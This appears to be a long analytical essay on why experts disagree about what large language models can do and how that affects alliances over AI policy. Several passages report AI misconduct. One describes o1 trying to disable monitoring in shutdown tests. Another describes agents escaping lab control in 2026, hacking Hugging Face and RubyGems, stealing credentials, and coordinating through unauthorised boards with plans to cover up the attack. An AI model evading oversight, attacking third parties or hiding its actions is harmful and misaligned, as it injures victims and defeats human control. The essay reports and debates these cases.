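| People distrust whoever supplies the evidence | Independent checks persuade where company announcements don't |
| People protect their income or career | Beliefs change after people change jobs |

The first explanation goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who pointed out in 1906 that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. Suppose a hypothesis *H* and supporting assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ together imply an observation *O*. If *O* doesn't occur, then *H* or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. The philosopher W. V. Quine concluded in 1951 that "any statement can be held true come what may" if people change enough of their other beliefs.

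Scientists defend their core beliefs against contrary evidence, often sensibly. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they guessed at another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher whose work influenced Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith, used such cases to distinguish two kinds of research programme. Both have a hard core that researchers defend by adjusting a "protective belt" of other assumptions. In a progressive programme, the adjustments predict new facts, and some of the predictions come true. In a degenerating one, they only explain away what has already happened.

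Both sides of the LLM dispute defend their core belief with secondary claims, which Lakatos called a protective belt. Critics can explain a success by saying that the answers leaked into the training data, and realists can explain a failure by saying that the prompt was bad, the harness was unfair or the next model will manage. Some of these claims pass Lakatos's test of predicting something new. If answers leaked, models should do worse on fresh questions, and sometimes they do. OpenAI's complaint about the settings of ARC-AGI-3 implied that a model would score higher if it kept its reasoning between moves, and it did. Bender and Koller's suggestion that accurate translation may not require understanding does less well, because it predicts nothing new. The protective-belt explanation has the most evidence specific to AI, but it describes how people keep a belief, not why they want to.

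Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notes, published as *On Certainty*, suggest why evidence may be unable to affect some beliefs. People can investigate one thing only if they leave others undoubted: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." In 1985 the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that two people who don't share a background of undoubted beliefs have a "deep disagreement", which argument can't resolve because argument depends on that shared background. In the LLM dispute, one possible hinge is the assumption that anything that consistently acts intelligently is intelligent. Another is that processing symbols can never give them meaning.

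The eight-week exchange that Rosenberg and colleagues ran seems to fit the idea of incompatible hinges, because the worried participants and the sceptics understood each other's arguments but barely changed their estimates. However, they could name events that would change their minds, which people with incompatible hinges should find difficult. Bender and Koller also gave a step-by-step argument for their conclusion, whereas nobody thinks to argue for a real hinge. People can also abandon hinges. One of Wittgenstein's examples was the certainty that nobody had ever been on the Moon, and his notes came out in 1969, the year of the first landing.

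Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, offers a social explanation called identity-protective cognition: people resist facts when accepting them would hurt their standing among friends and allies. In the best-known experiment, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. A rash improved in 223 of the 298 patients who used the cream and 107 of the 128 who didn't. More patients improved with the cream, but the rates were 75% with it and 84% without it, so patients did better without the cream. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of handgun bans on crime. People who were good with numbers usually interpreted the skin cream results correctly. With the gun results, they did much better when the correct answer suited their politics, so the gap between liberals and conservatives was widest among the most numerate.

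That last finding is in dispute. A large preregistered replication, published in 2021 by Emil Persson and colleagues, did not find that numeracy widened the gap. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have raised the more basic problem that political groups also differ in what they already believe. People who have reason to think a result is wrong will check it more carefully, even without group loyalty.

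Little of the evidence about identity is specific to AI. Field's finding that people who knew the safety literature were slightly less sceptical doesn't show groups moving apart, and his survey didn't measure loyalty. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, drawing on a survey of 129 US state legislators, describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and discusses whether that will last. If people's views of LLMs don't follow party lines, party loyalty can't explain much of them. Professional identity might explain more, since translators and illustrators have a good deal of self-respect at stake, but nobody seems to have tested this. The Swedish result about wolves gives some reason to look at beliefs first.

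Distrust is a simpler explanation. A reader who thinks a company would announce a triumph whether or not it was real learns almost nothing from the announcement. This attitude is often reasonable, because companies hide their training data and choose which results to publish. If distrust is the reason for doubt, independent checks should reduce it, and the Riemann proof came close to testing this. People outside Anthropic had already certified the proof by the time Marcus praised it. He didn't say that the checks persuaded him, but he never disputed that the proof was valid. Independent checks do much less to resolve doubts about whether models understand, since people can accept every result and still have those doubts.

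Both sides can easily be accused of having a financial interest. AI companies' staff often own shares, and prominent critics sell books and give paid talks. If money strongly shaped beliefs, people's views should match their employers' interests, but some well-known cases don't fit. LeCun said LLMs would never reach human-level intelligence while Meta, then his employer, was spending heavily on them. Kokotajlo kept his view of AI's dangers even when he expected it to cost him most of his wealth. Two cases can't settle the matter, and the Anthropic survey couldn't separate the effects of financial interest and experience. Financial interest may affect which results people mention more than it affects what they believe.

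### "The Mimicry Trap"

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Giorgio Gilestro (2026), a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, argues that some sceptics have arranged their beliefs so that no evidence could change them. In his account, the sceptic is already committed to the view that a certain kind of thing can't have a certain ability. When the thing behaves in a way that would count as evidence of the ability in anything else, the sceptic reclassifies the behaviour as imitation and keeps the commitment.

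Gilestro finds this pattern in cases unrelated to computers. In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned Phillis Wheatley, a young enslaved woman, and certified that she had written her own poems. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Gilestro compares only the form of the reasoning, and says that nothing in the LLM debate is in any way comparable to the wrongs done to enslaved people. He also cites bumblebees that learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar by watching another bee. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the one they had seen move, so they weren't simply copying. He says sceptics still called this reflex.

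He proposes seven questions for detecting the trap. A bad answer to any of the first three is enough to indicate it, while bad answers to the other four count only if they form a pattern.

| Test | Question for the sceptic |
|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? |
| Invisible absence | Are you saying that something unobservable is missing? |
| Ontological precedence | Does your conclusion follow simply from what the thing is? |
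| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to humans? |
| Goal-post | Did your criteria change after the system met them? |
| Mechanism | Do you object to how it works and ignore what it does? |
| Contamination | Do you treat learning from data as disqualifying? |

The "concession test" combines the first three questions into one. The sceptic supposes that LLMs keep improving as they have for the past five years, until they match or exceed human experts on new problems, and says at what point this would stop being mimicry. The answer must describe a test somebody could run, and the same result must count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. The sceptic must give the answer before the evidence arrives and promise to abide by it.

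Marcus passes Gilestro's test because he and Brundage agreed in writing that success on eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Gilestro also accepts doubts about grounding, agency or the quality of benchmarks, as long as the doubter says what would resolve them. His main target is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who holds that intelligence requires handling meaning, that LLMs handle only form, and that they therefore have no intelligence. The argument is valid, but nothing an LLM does could count against it unless someone finds a separate way to test whether LLMs handle only form. Gyges made much the same complaint about Bender and Koller.

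Gilestro also puts the point in terms of probability. Let *E* be the hidden essence that supposedly separates real intelligence from a perfect imitation. If the evidence is equally likely with or without *E*, or P(evidence | *E*) = P(evidence | not *E*), no observation can change the probability of *E*. Searle's defenders would reply that *E* makes a difference to the man in the room, who knows which language he understands, but that evidence is available only to someone who can take the LLM's point of view.

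Some of Gilestro's verdicts are too severe. He calls the continued use of "stochastic parrots" unfalsifiable, but Bender and Koller made a testable prediction that a system trained on text would fail at requests like the one about the bear, and it has largely proved wrong. The trap better describes people who kept the conclusion after that prediction failed. His demand for consistency is also too simple. As Mancoridis and colleagues argued, an exam that exposes the ways people misunderstand a concept may miss the ways an LLM does. A sceptic can therefore fairly ask more of a machine, but should say which kind of false pass the extra test would rule out.

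### The same question for realists

Gilestro thinks the burden of proof has shifted, so people should now ask which failures would justify a lower opinion of LLMs, but he doesn't name any. Realists should have an answer, because they too can explain away almost any failure. A failed test may have used an old model or a poor prompt, and "the next version will do it" can't be proved false unless it comes with a date.

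Brundage has answered by betting on the ten tasks. The forecasters behind *AI 2027* publish dates and revise them. At the end of 2025 they pushed back their estimate for the full automation of coding by roughly three years, mostly because they expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point, and in 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier. But these revisions were about how fast AI will progress, and it is much harder to find a prominent realist who has said what would show that the ability isn't general.

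One possible answer is a test that compares programming with other work. A realist could agree to consider LLMs less general if, at the end of 2028, agents finish week-long programming projects but still can't do a day's open-ended work in most other office professions without someone checking each step. To satisfy Gilestro's second condition, people would have to be able to pass the test. A human programmer can't do most other jobs either, at least not on the first day, so a fair test would give the agent as much training as a new employee gets. Judges would also have to choose the professions in advance.

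### People who changed their minds

Several experts have changed their views about machine intelligence because of evidence, which would rarely happen if those views were as fixed as a religion. One is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. In May 2023, just after leaving Google to speak freely about AI's risks, Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his view on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people. He had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more.

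Hinton gave two reasons for changing his forecast and his level of alarm. LLMs seemed to store far more knowledge than any person while using perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, so their way of learning might be better than ours. Identical copies of a model can also learn different things and then pool them, which people can't do. But Hinton had spent his career arguing that neural networks could think, and that belief didn't change, so his case is only weak evidence that deep beliefs can.

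Douglas Hofstadter's case is stronger evidence of a deep commitment. He is a cognitive scientist who guessed in 1979 that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, and he became a well-known critic of LLMs. In 2022 he and a colleague published GPT-3's replies to absurd questions. When asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 gave a date. A year later he told an interviewer that it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had come to think that the human mind was less mysterious than he imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, so the change reached one of his deepest beliefs, his view of what a mind is.

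Hofstadter's change of mind may not have been as sudden as it sounded. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk*, which published extracts from the interview, notes that he had been saying similar things in private since at least 2014. He also continued to dislike what the machines wrote, and that July he published an essay in The Atlantic attacking a piece GPT-4 had written in his voice. *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* criticises the framework for having no separate account of emotion, particularly in disputes tied to people's identities. Hofstadter's case shows why the framework might need one, since he found the new belief horrible and adopted it anyway.

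More recent converts describe smaller, more practical shocks. In April 2023 the computer scientist Donald Knuth had 20 questions put to ChatGPT. It invented the chapter structure of a Leon Uris novel, and according to cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*, Knuth concluded that people were "studying the task of how to fake it". In February 2026 he learned that Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks, about routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Knuth (2026) opens *Claude's Cycles* with "Shock! Shock!" and says he will have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days". Claude sometimes got stuck during the session and had to be reminded to record its progress.

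The same month, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland published COMBINE-lab's *A skeptic's guide to generative AI coding* (2026). The writer had been outspoken about the mistakes AI coding tools make, and had tested them on class projects, which they either failed or completed to a standard that would be poor even for an undergraduate. One early success was highly optimised code that proved useful in the laboratory's software. More successes followed, and respected colleagues were increasingly using the tools.

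Knuth and the Maryland scientist both responded to work they could judge for themselves, on problems they already knew well. We would expect this if their doubts came from distrust of companies. It also fits the idea that their doubts relied on supporting assumptions that eventually failed, because nobody could have leaked an answer that Knuth himself didn't have. We can't tell from a single account whether the Maryland scientist treated colleagues' experience as evidence or followed the group.

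These cases show that people can change their minds, but not how often they do. Neither Knuth nor the Maryland scientist was defending a published theory that machines can't understand. Bender, who was defending one, hasn't changed her view. The sample is also skewed, because a famous sceptic who changes their mind is more newsworthy than a professor who tries the latest model and keeps the same opinion.

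## What the disagreement does to alliances over AI policy

Bender's view of language models has also affected whom she will work with. In March 2023 an open letter called for several rules that she wanted and cited her paper in support, but she and her co-authors publicly rejected the letter.

### A letter that cited both papers

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) draws on both sides of the dispute about LLMs. The letter, which more than 31,000 people eventually signed, called for a pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4. It begins with the claim that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" among the research that supports this. It also cites Bubeck's "Sparks" paper for the claim that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks.

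The letter also contains a longer list of policies, which got less attention than the pause. Its signatories wanted new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm, watermarks to identify machine-made media, tracking of large pools of computing power, and public money for safety research.

The four researchers who wrote the parrots paper replied to the pause letter on 31 March, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations, some of which they had proposed in 2021, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed the good ideas. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models.

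One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, raised two more objections in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Lawmakers have since found a workable answer by counting the calculations used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10^25. Mitchell also said that the letter treated questionable ideas as given, and so promoted "a set of priorities and a narrative on AI" that suited the institute's supporters. Better drafting could not have met that objection. The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was Elon Musk's foundation, which gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Musk signed the letter and had registered his own new AI company that same month.

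Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, took a position between the two. PC Gamer quotes her as saying that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make existential risks worse, since the systems already in use could distort decisions about climate change or nuclear war. A letter based on her premise could have kept most of the policy list, and the "Stochastic Parrots" authors might have signed it. But it would have been harder to explain why laboratories should stop at GPT-4 in particular.

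No leading laboratory paused. That October, the institute and the youth group Encode Justice published another letter calling for three US policies to address both present harms and future threats.

### Two camps or nine

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, he wrote that outsiders tend to think AI "is fake and sucks", while people who build or study it tend to think it is "real and dangerous". He put himself in the second camp, citing ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users as evidence that AI was real and OpenAI's tests of its o1 model as evidence that it was dangerous. When the test indicated that o1 would be shut down for pursuing its goal, the model tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases.

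Newton's complaint was partly political. People who expect the AI industry to collapse have no reason to plan for its success, and he thought they took a "phony comfort" in expecting it to fail.

Newton's main example was Gary Marcus, who replied within hours in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. Marcus called the division a false dichotomy, because an overrated system can still write propaganda or help an army choose the wrong target. Although he disagreed with Newton about the technology, he wanted much the same from governments. He agreed that AI needs a dedicated regulator, and wrote that even a 5% chance that he was wrong about the limits of LLMs was a good reason to start preparing, since a global treaty takes about a decade.

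The educator Benjamin Riley sorted sceptics into nine groups in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* and found that only one, the "neo-Luddite wing", came close to Newton's first camp. He wrote that Gebru and Bender "absolutely do not believe that AI is fake" and that they see its power as dangerous.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, gave the most useful reply for policy in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. He described two ways a technology can fail. It can work as its makers intended and have bad effects at scale, or institutions can come to depend on it even though it doesn't work. His example was ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. Early critics assumed it worked and worried about privacy. Years later, an audit in New York found it was wasting officers' time.

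These two failures call for different rules. If ShotSpotter works, a city has to decide how much its police should listen to, but if it doesn't, the city needs independent tests before it buys. Newton's two camps don't account for a product that is dangerous because it works badly. But he was right that people should plan for continued progress, which was faster in 2026 than many sceptics had expected.

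### "Spicy autocomplete"

By early 2026 the disagreement had become an argument about the political left. In February, Dan Kagan-Kans wrote in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer, that left-wing intellectuals treat the question of what LLMs can do as settled. He quoted four magazines that had dismissed LLMs in similar terms. The Nation, for instance, had compared what AI knows to what a calculator knows. Doctorow had called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

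Kagan-Kans traced these remarks to Bender, whose claim that a model trained on form cannot learn meaning "in principle" is a philosophical position. He thought most people who repeat it believe they are talking about measured abilities.

Kagan-Kans argued that the confusion will hurt the left. If AI is fake, nobody needs to do more than expose it, and perhaps not even that, because the bubble will burst by itself. In autumn 2025 the magazine n+1 predicted that AI progress would stall, and a few weeks later companies released three much better models. People who expect a stall don't design an income scheme for displaced workers. They may also fall behind in using the tools. He cited a survey in which 44% of Republican political consultants used AI at work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones.

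Kagan-Kans also compared the left's attitude toward AI with climate denial. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter until someone explains how it absorbs heat, and "it only predicts the next token" sounds just as trivial. The comparison shows that a simple mechanism can have large effects, but it fits the politics less well. Many opponents of climate policy denied the problem because they didn't want regulation, whereas Bender and Gebru deny that LLMs are intelligent and want more regulation.

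Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, replied with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to state laws on AI, the 2023 strikes in which actors and screenwriters demanded limits on its use, and successful campaigns against data centres. He also called Transformer an effective altruist newsletter and wondered whether such complaints were meant to change the terms of the debate. Merchant and Kagan-Kans could both be right, because Kagan-Kans was mostly writing about magazines and Merchant about campaigns, and a union can win a clause on AI in its contract without having any view on AGI.

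### The escaped agents

In late July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped the company's control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes the disclosures that followed. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. In September OpenAI admitted that its agents had also broken into a German wiki and RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign", but the researchers who discovered the RubyGems attack said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials.

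In August, outside investigators had reported that the attack on Hugging Face was much bigger than anyone had suspected. About 1,200 agents had coordinated it through message boards they had set up without permission, where they left tens of thousands of messages, including plans to cover up the attack. Cotra, who worked on the report, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure was an impression rather than a measurement, but she had read the evidence closely.

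Then, on 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within weeks, Coxon's thread had 173 million views, according to Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

The Nation published Futrelle's article on 14 September and told readers in the subheading to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". Seven months earlier, Kagan-Kans had cited the magazine as an example of the left's complacency. A magazine can publish writers who disagree, so this doesn't prove that anyone there changed their mind. But Futrelle shows that a writer on the left can share the safety researchers' alarm without accepting many claims about machine minds. He was alarmed by how persistent and well coordinated the agents were, though he wrote that they were not superhumanly intelligent and could not feel the excitement their messages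 expressed.

Two days earlier, Merchant (2026) had interpreted the same events differently in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*. He accepted that companies had "allowed their AI systems to carry out felony hacks" but blamed the people who built and directed those systems. He told readers not to worry about extinction and repeated his charge that the industry uses such talk as "doom marketing". But he thought the fear might help the movement against big technology companies. Benefiting from a belief he considers false is risky for Merchant's side, because people who join a campaign out of fear of extinction may leave once a company convinces them that its models are under control.

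The incidents didn't persuade everyone that AI itself was the danger. A month later, in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviewed Kaplan about what the incidents had and hadn't shown. Kaplan still thought the doomers were mistaken.

### Warnings in court and a refusal

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, comes from a different tradition from the safety movement, but the plaintiffs cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten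 humanity.

If the companies' leaders meant their warnings, they have admitted to building something they think might kill people. If the warnings were advertising, as Merchant and Gebru suspect, the companies may have misled the public. But proving that the advertising was misleading wouldn't get the plaintiffs the halt to training they want, because the natural remedy is to stop the advertising. To win a halt, they probably have to persuade a judge that the danger is real.

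Bender has moved further from any such alliance. On 28 August, amid the revelations about escaped agents, Bender (2026) announced a newsletter, written with Decca Muldowney, about leaving the "untenable, uncomfortable middle ground" for "firm 'AI' resistance".

Four days after the lawsuit, Bender and Hanna recorded *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. The title refers to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill in Congress that other critics have called a giveaway to the data centre industry. In the episode notes, they welcome voters' rejection of data centres in that month's elections, then complain that top Democrats have responded by getting closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" grifters. Calling safety advocates grifters accuses them of dishonesty, not just error, and may be an example of the devil shift. But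 Bender and Hanna also have a practical grievance, because a party that discusses superintelligence while making data centres easier to build offers them nothing they want.

### Which rules need an answer

Some policies make sense only if LLMs are, or soon will be, highly capable. Others make sense either way.

| Policy | What a supporter has to believe about LLMs | What supporters could still disagree about |
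|---|---|---|
| Limits on data centres | Nothing | Whether to stop construction or make companies pay its full costs |
| Liability for harm | They can do damage, even if only by mistake | Whether companies must insure against disasters without precedent |
| Outside audits | Companies' own claims are not enough | Whether to test for discrimination or for dangerous abilities |
| Labour protection | Employers will use them to cut jobs or pay | Whether the jobs will come back |
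| Security rules for testing agents | Agents can damage other people's systems | Whether an escape is negligence or an early sign of takeover |
| Limits on training | Stronger models would be much more harmful | When to lift the limits |
| Plans for loss of control | A system could resist correction | How much of a regulator's budget this deserves |

The issues in the last two rows cause the most trouble. A critic could support a limit on training for environmental reasons but would lift it once the power was clean, whereas a safety researcher would keep it until the models were safe. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 "Statement on Superintelligence", which has over 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and the public strongly supports it. Gebru, who dismisses all talk of such machines, would see this as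 a ban on something imaginary.

Agreement on the other rows can be shallower than it looks. Nearly everyone except the accelerationists wants audits, but an auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between checking whether a welfare office's software is biased and checking whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The right way to protect workers depends on how capable the machines are. A law that makes hasty layoffs expensive might be enough if Doctorow is right that AI can't do the jobs, but if it can, the workers will eventually need new occupations or another source of income.

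The summer's incidents made it much easier to agree on rules that require laboratories to contain their agents. Before July, the case for these rules depended mostly on forecasts and laboratory tests, but now it can rest on a list of victims. Hugging Face needed protection from those 1,200 agents whether or not the agents understood anything, so even someone who thinks LLMs only imitate intelligence can support strict security rules and fines for breaking them.

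### The case for setting the question aside

Catherine Bracy leads TechEquity, which coordinates more than 40 left-leaning groups working on AI rules in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she mostly agrees with Kagan-Kans about the left's failings, but thinks he and the sceptics are both wrong to focus on whether LLMs are intelligent. She argues that the question "doesn't really matter", at least politically, because LLMs are already changing society.

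Bracy's best evidence is a Future of Life Institute conference in New Orleans. Attendees ranged from supporters of Bernie Sanders to supporters of Steve Bannon, and included religious leaders and parents of children harmed by chatbots. Bracy had never met 97% of them. In two days they wrote the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which combines limits on corporate power with protection for families. Three years earlier, the same institute had organised the letter that the "Stochastic Parrots" authors rejected.

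The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of consensus an "incompletely theorized agreement". For example, people can agree to protect an endangered species even if one thinks God made it and another wants to study it for new drugs. In 2021, *Bridging the Gap* proposed that people worried about near-term risks from AI should cooperate in this way with people worried about long-term risks.

Some opponents may already agree on more than they admit. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, an essay written as a letter from Rand, Robbins (2026) tells Alexander and Pinker that they both consider AI dangerous and want to regulate it without banning it. On this reading, they disagree only about the nature of the machine. This slightly oversimplifies the dispute, because a regulator who put the chance of extinction at one in four would act very differently from one who found the idea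 preposterous.

Bracy does take a position on some questions about ability. She says that the left can't keep calling AI "fake or inconsequential", which is a claim about how useful LLMs are and how much change they will bring. Her argument for setting questions about LLMs aside works for understanding and consciousness, but less well for general ability. Jon Bateman gave a reason for this when he interviewed Merchant for the Carnegie Endowment. He said that if companies are mainly using AI as an excuse for layoffs and the technology then flops, the problem would probably end fairly quickly on its own. A government's expectations about the technology would therefore determine whether it plans for a few bad years or rebuilds its welfare system.

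### The case against an alliance

Critics who refuse to join have three main arguments. The first is that signing a joint letter publicly endorses its premise. If Bender's name appeared below a sentence about "powerful digital minds", readers would conclude that even the sceptics now believe in them, and investors might too. Signing would therefore strengthen the exaggerated belief in AI that, in these critics' view, gets people sacked.

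The second is about legislators' attention. Their time is limited, so discussing extinction leaves less of it for wages or water. Mitchell made a version of this argument in 2023 when she told Reuters that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

The third is that companies benefit from opponents who share their view of the product. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, one of the replies to Newton, accused the industry of cultivating "its own critics who obscure the root of the problem".

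The dispute depends on whether an alliance would improve a bill's chances enough to outweigh the harm from the hype it spreads. Suppose an audit bill has a 20% chance of passing if critics campaign alone and a 50% chance if they join the safety groups. Joining is then worthwhile unless the harm from the hype exceeds 30% of the bill's benefit. Nobody has measured either effect, and people who dislike each other will estimate them differently.

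The limited evidence on attention doesn't favour the critics. Johnston cites polling suggesting that public attention to AI rose more in the week after Coxon's resignation than in the previous year. Most of the coverage that week was about extinction, yet two months later voters still turned against data centres. Many local campaigns were already under way by then, so this is only weak evidence that fear of extinction helped them, but it counts against the idea that such fear keeps people from caring about other AI issues. The critics' argument about endorsement is stronger, but it has a partial answer. Critics who won't sign a letter because of its preamble can still support a bill for its operative clauses.

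Hostility makes even that difficult. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI risk programme at Cambridge, told Transformer that people on the left regularly call him a useful idiot for big technology companies. Bracy, from the other side, complains that AI safety groups seem to save their harshest criticism for progressives.

### Agreement about ability, and little else

A shared belief in LLMs' ability has not made allies of safety researchers and accelerationists, who also have a common ancestry according to the TESCREAL charge. The two groups have paid for opposing advertisements. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, ran for Congress on a promise to regulate AI. By early 2026 Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry, had spent over $1 million against him, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Wealthy safety advocates gave heavily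 to his campaign, and a new fund ran advertisements for him. As of 31 December, all of that fund's money had come from a single Anthropic employee.

The division got sharper after Coxon resigned. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts attacking people who warn about AI, and found that many came from accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen's venture capital firm or Leading the Future. President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Johnston chose the accounts because they were spreading these attacks, so the collection shows who was promoting such views but not how common they are. Meanwhile, Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed finding ways to pace AI development. That split the people who build AI from some of the people who invest in it, although both groups think AI works.

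People who agree that the danger is exaggerated haven't formed an alliance either. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR, describes a range of competing factions rather than two sides, and the attacks that Johnston collected support that description. One attack was the claim that safety warnings are a paid campaign to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Gebru has said something similar for years, and Johnston found a few people on the left who joined in because they consider the warnings hype. But Gebru wants governments to control the companies much more tightly, while Leading the Future spends money to oppose politicians who try to do that.
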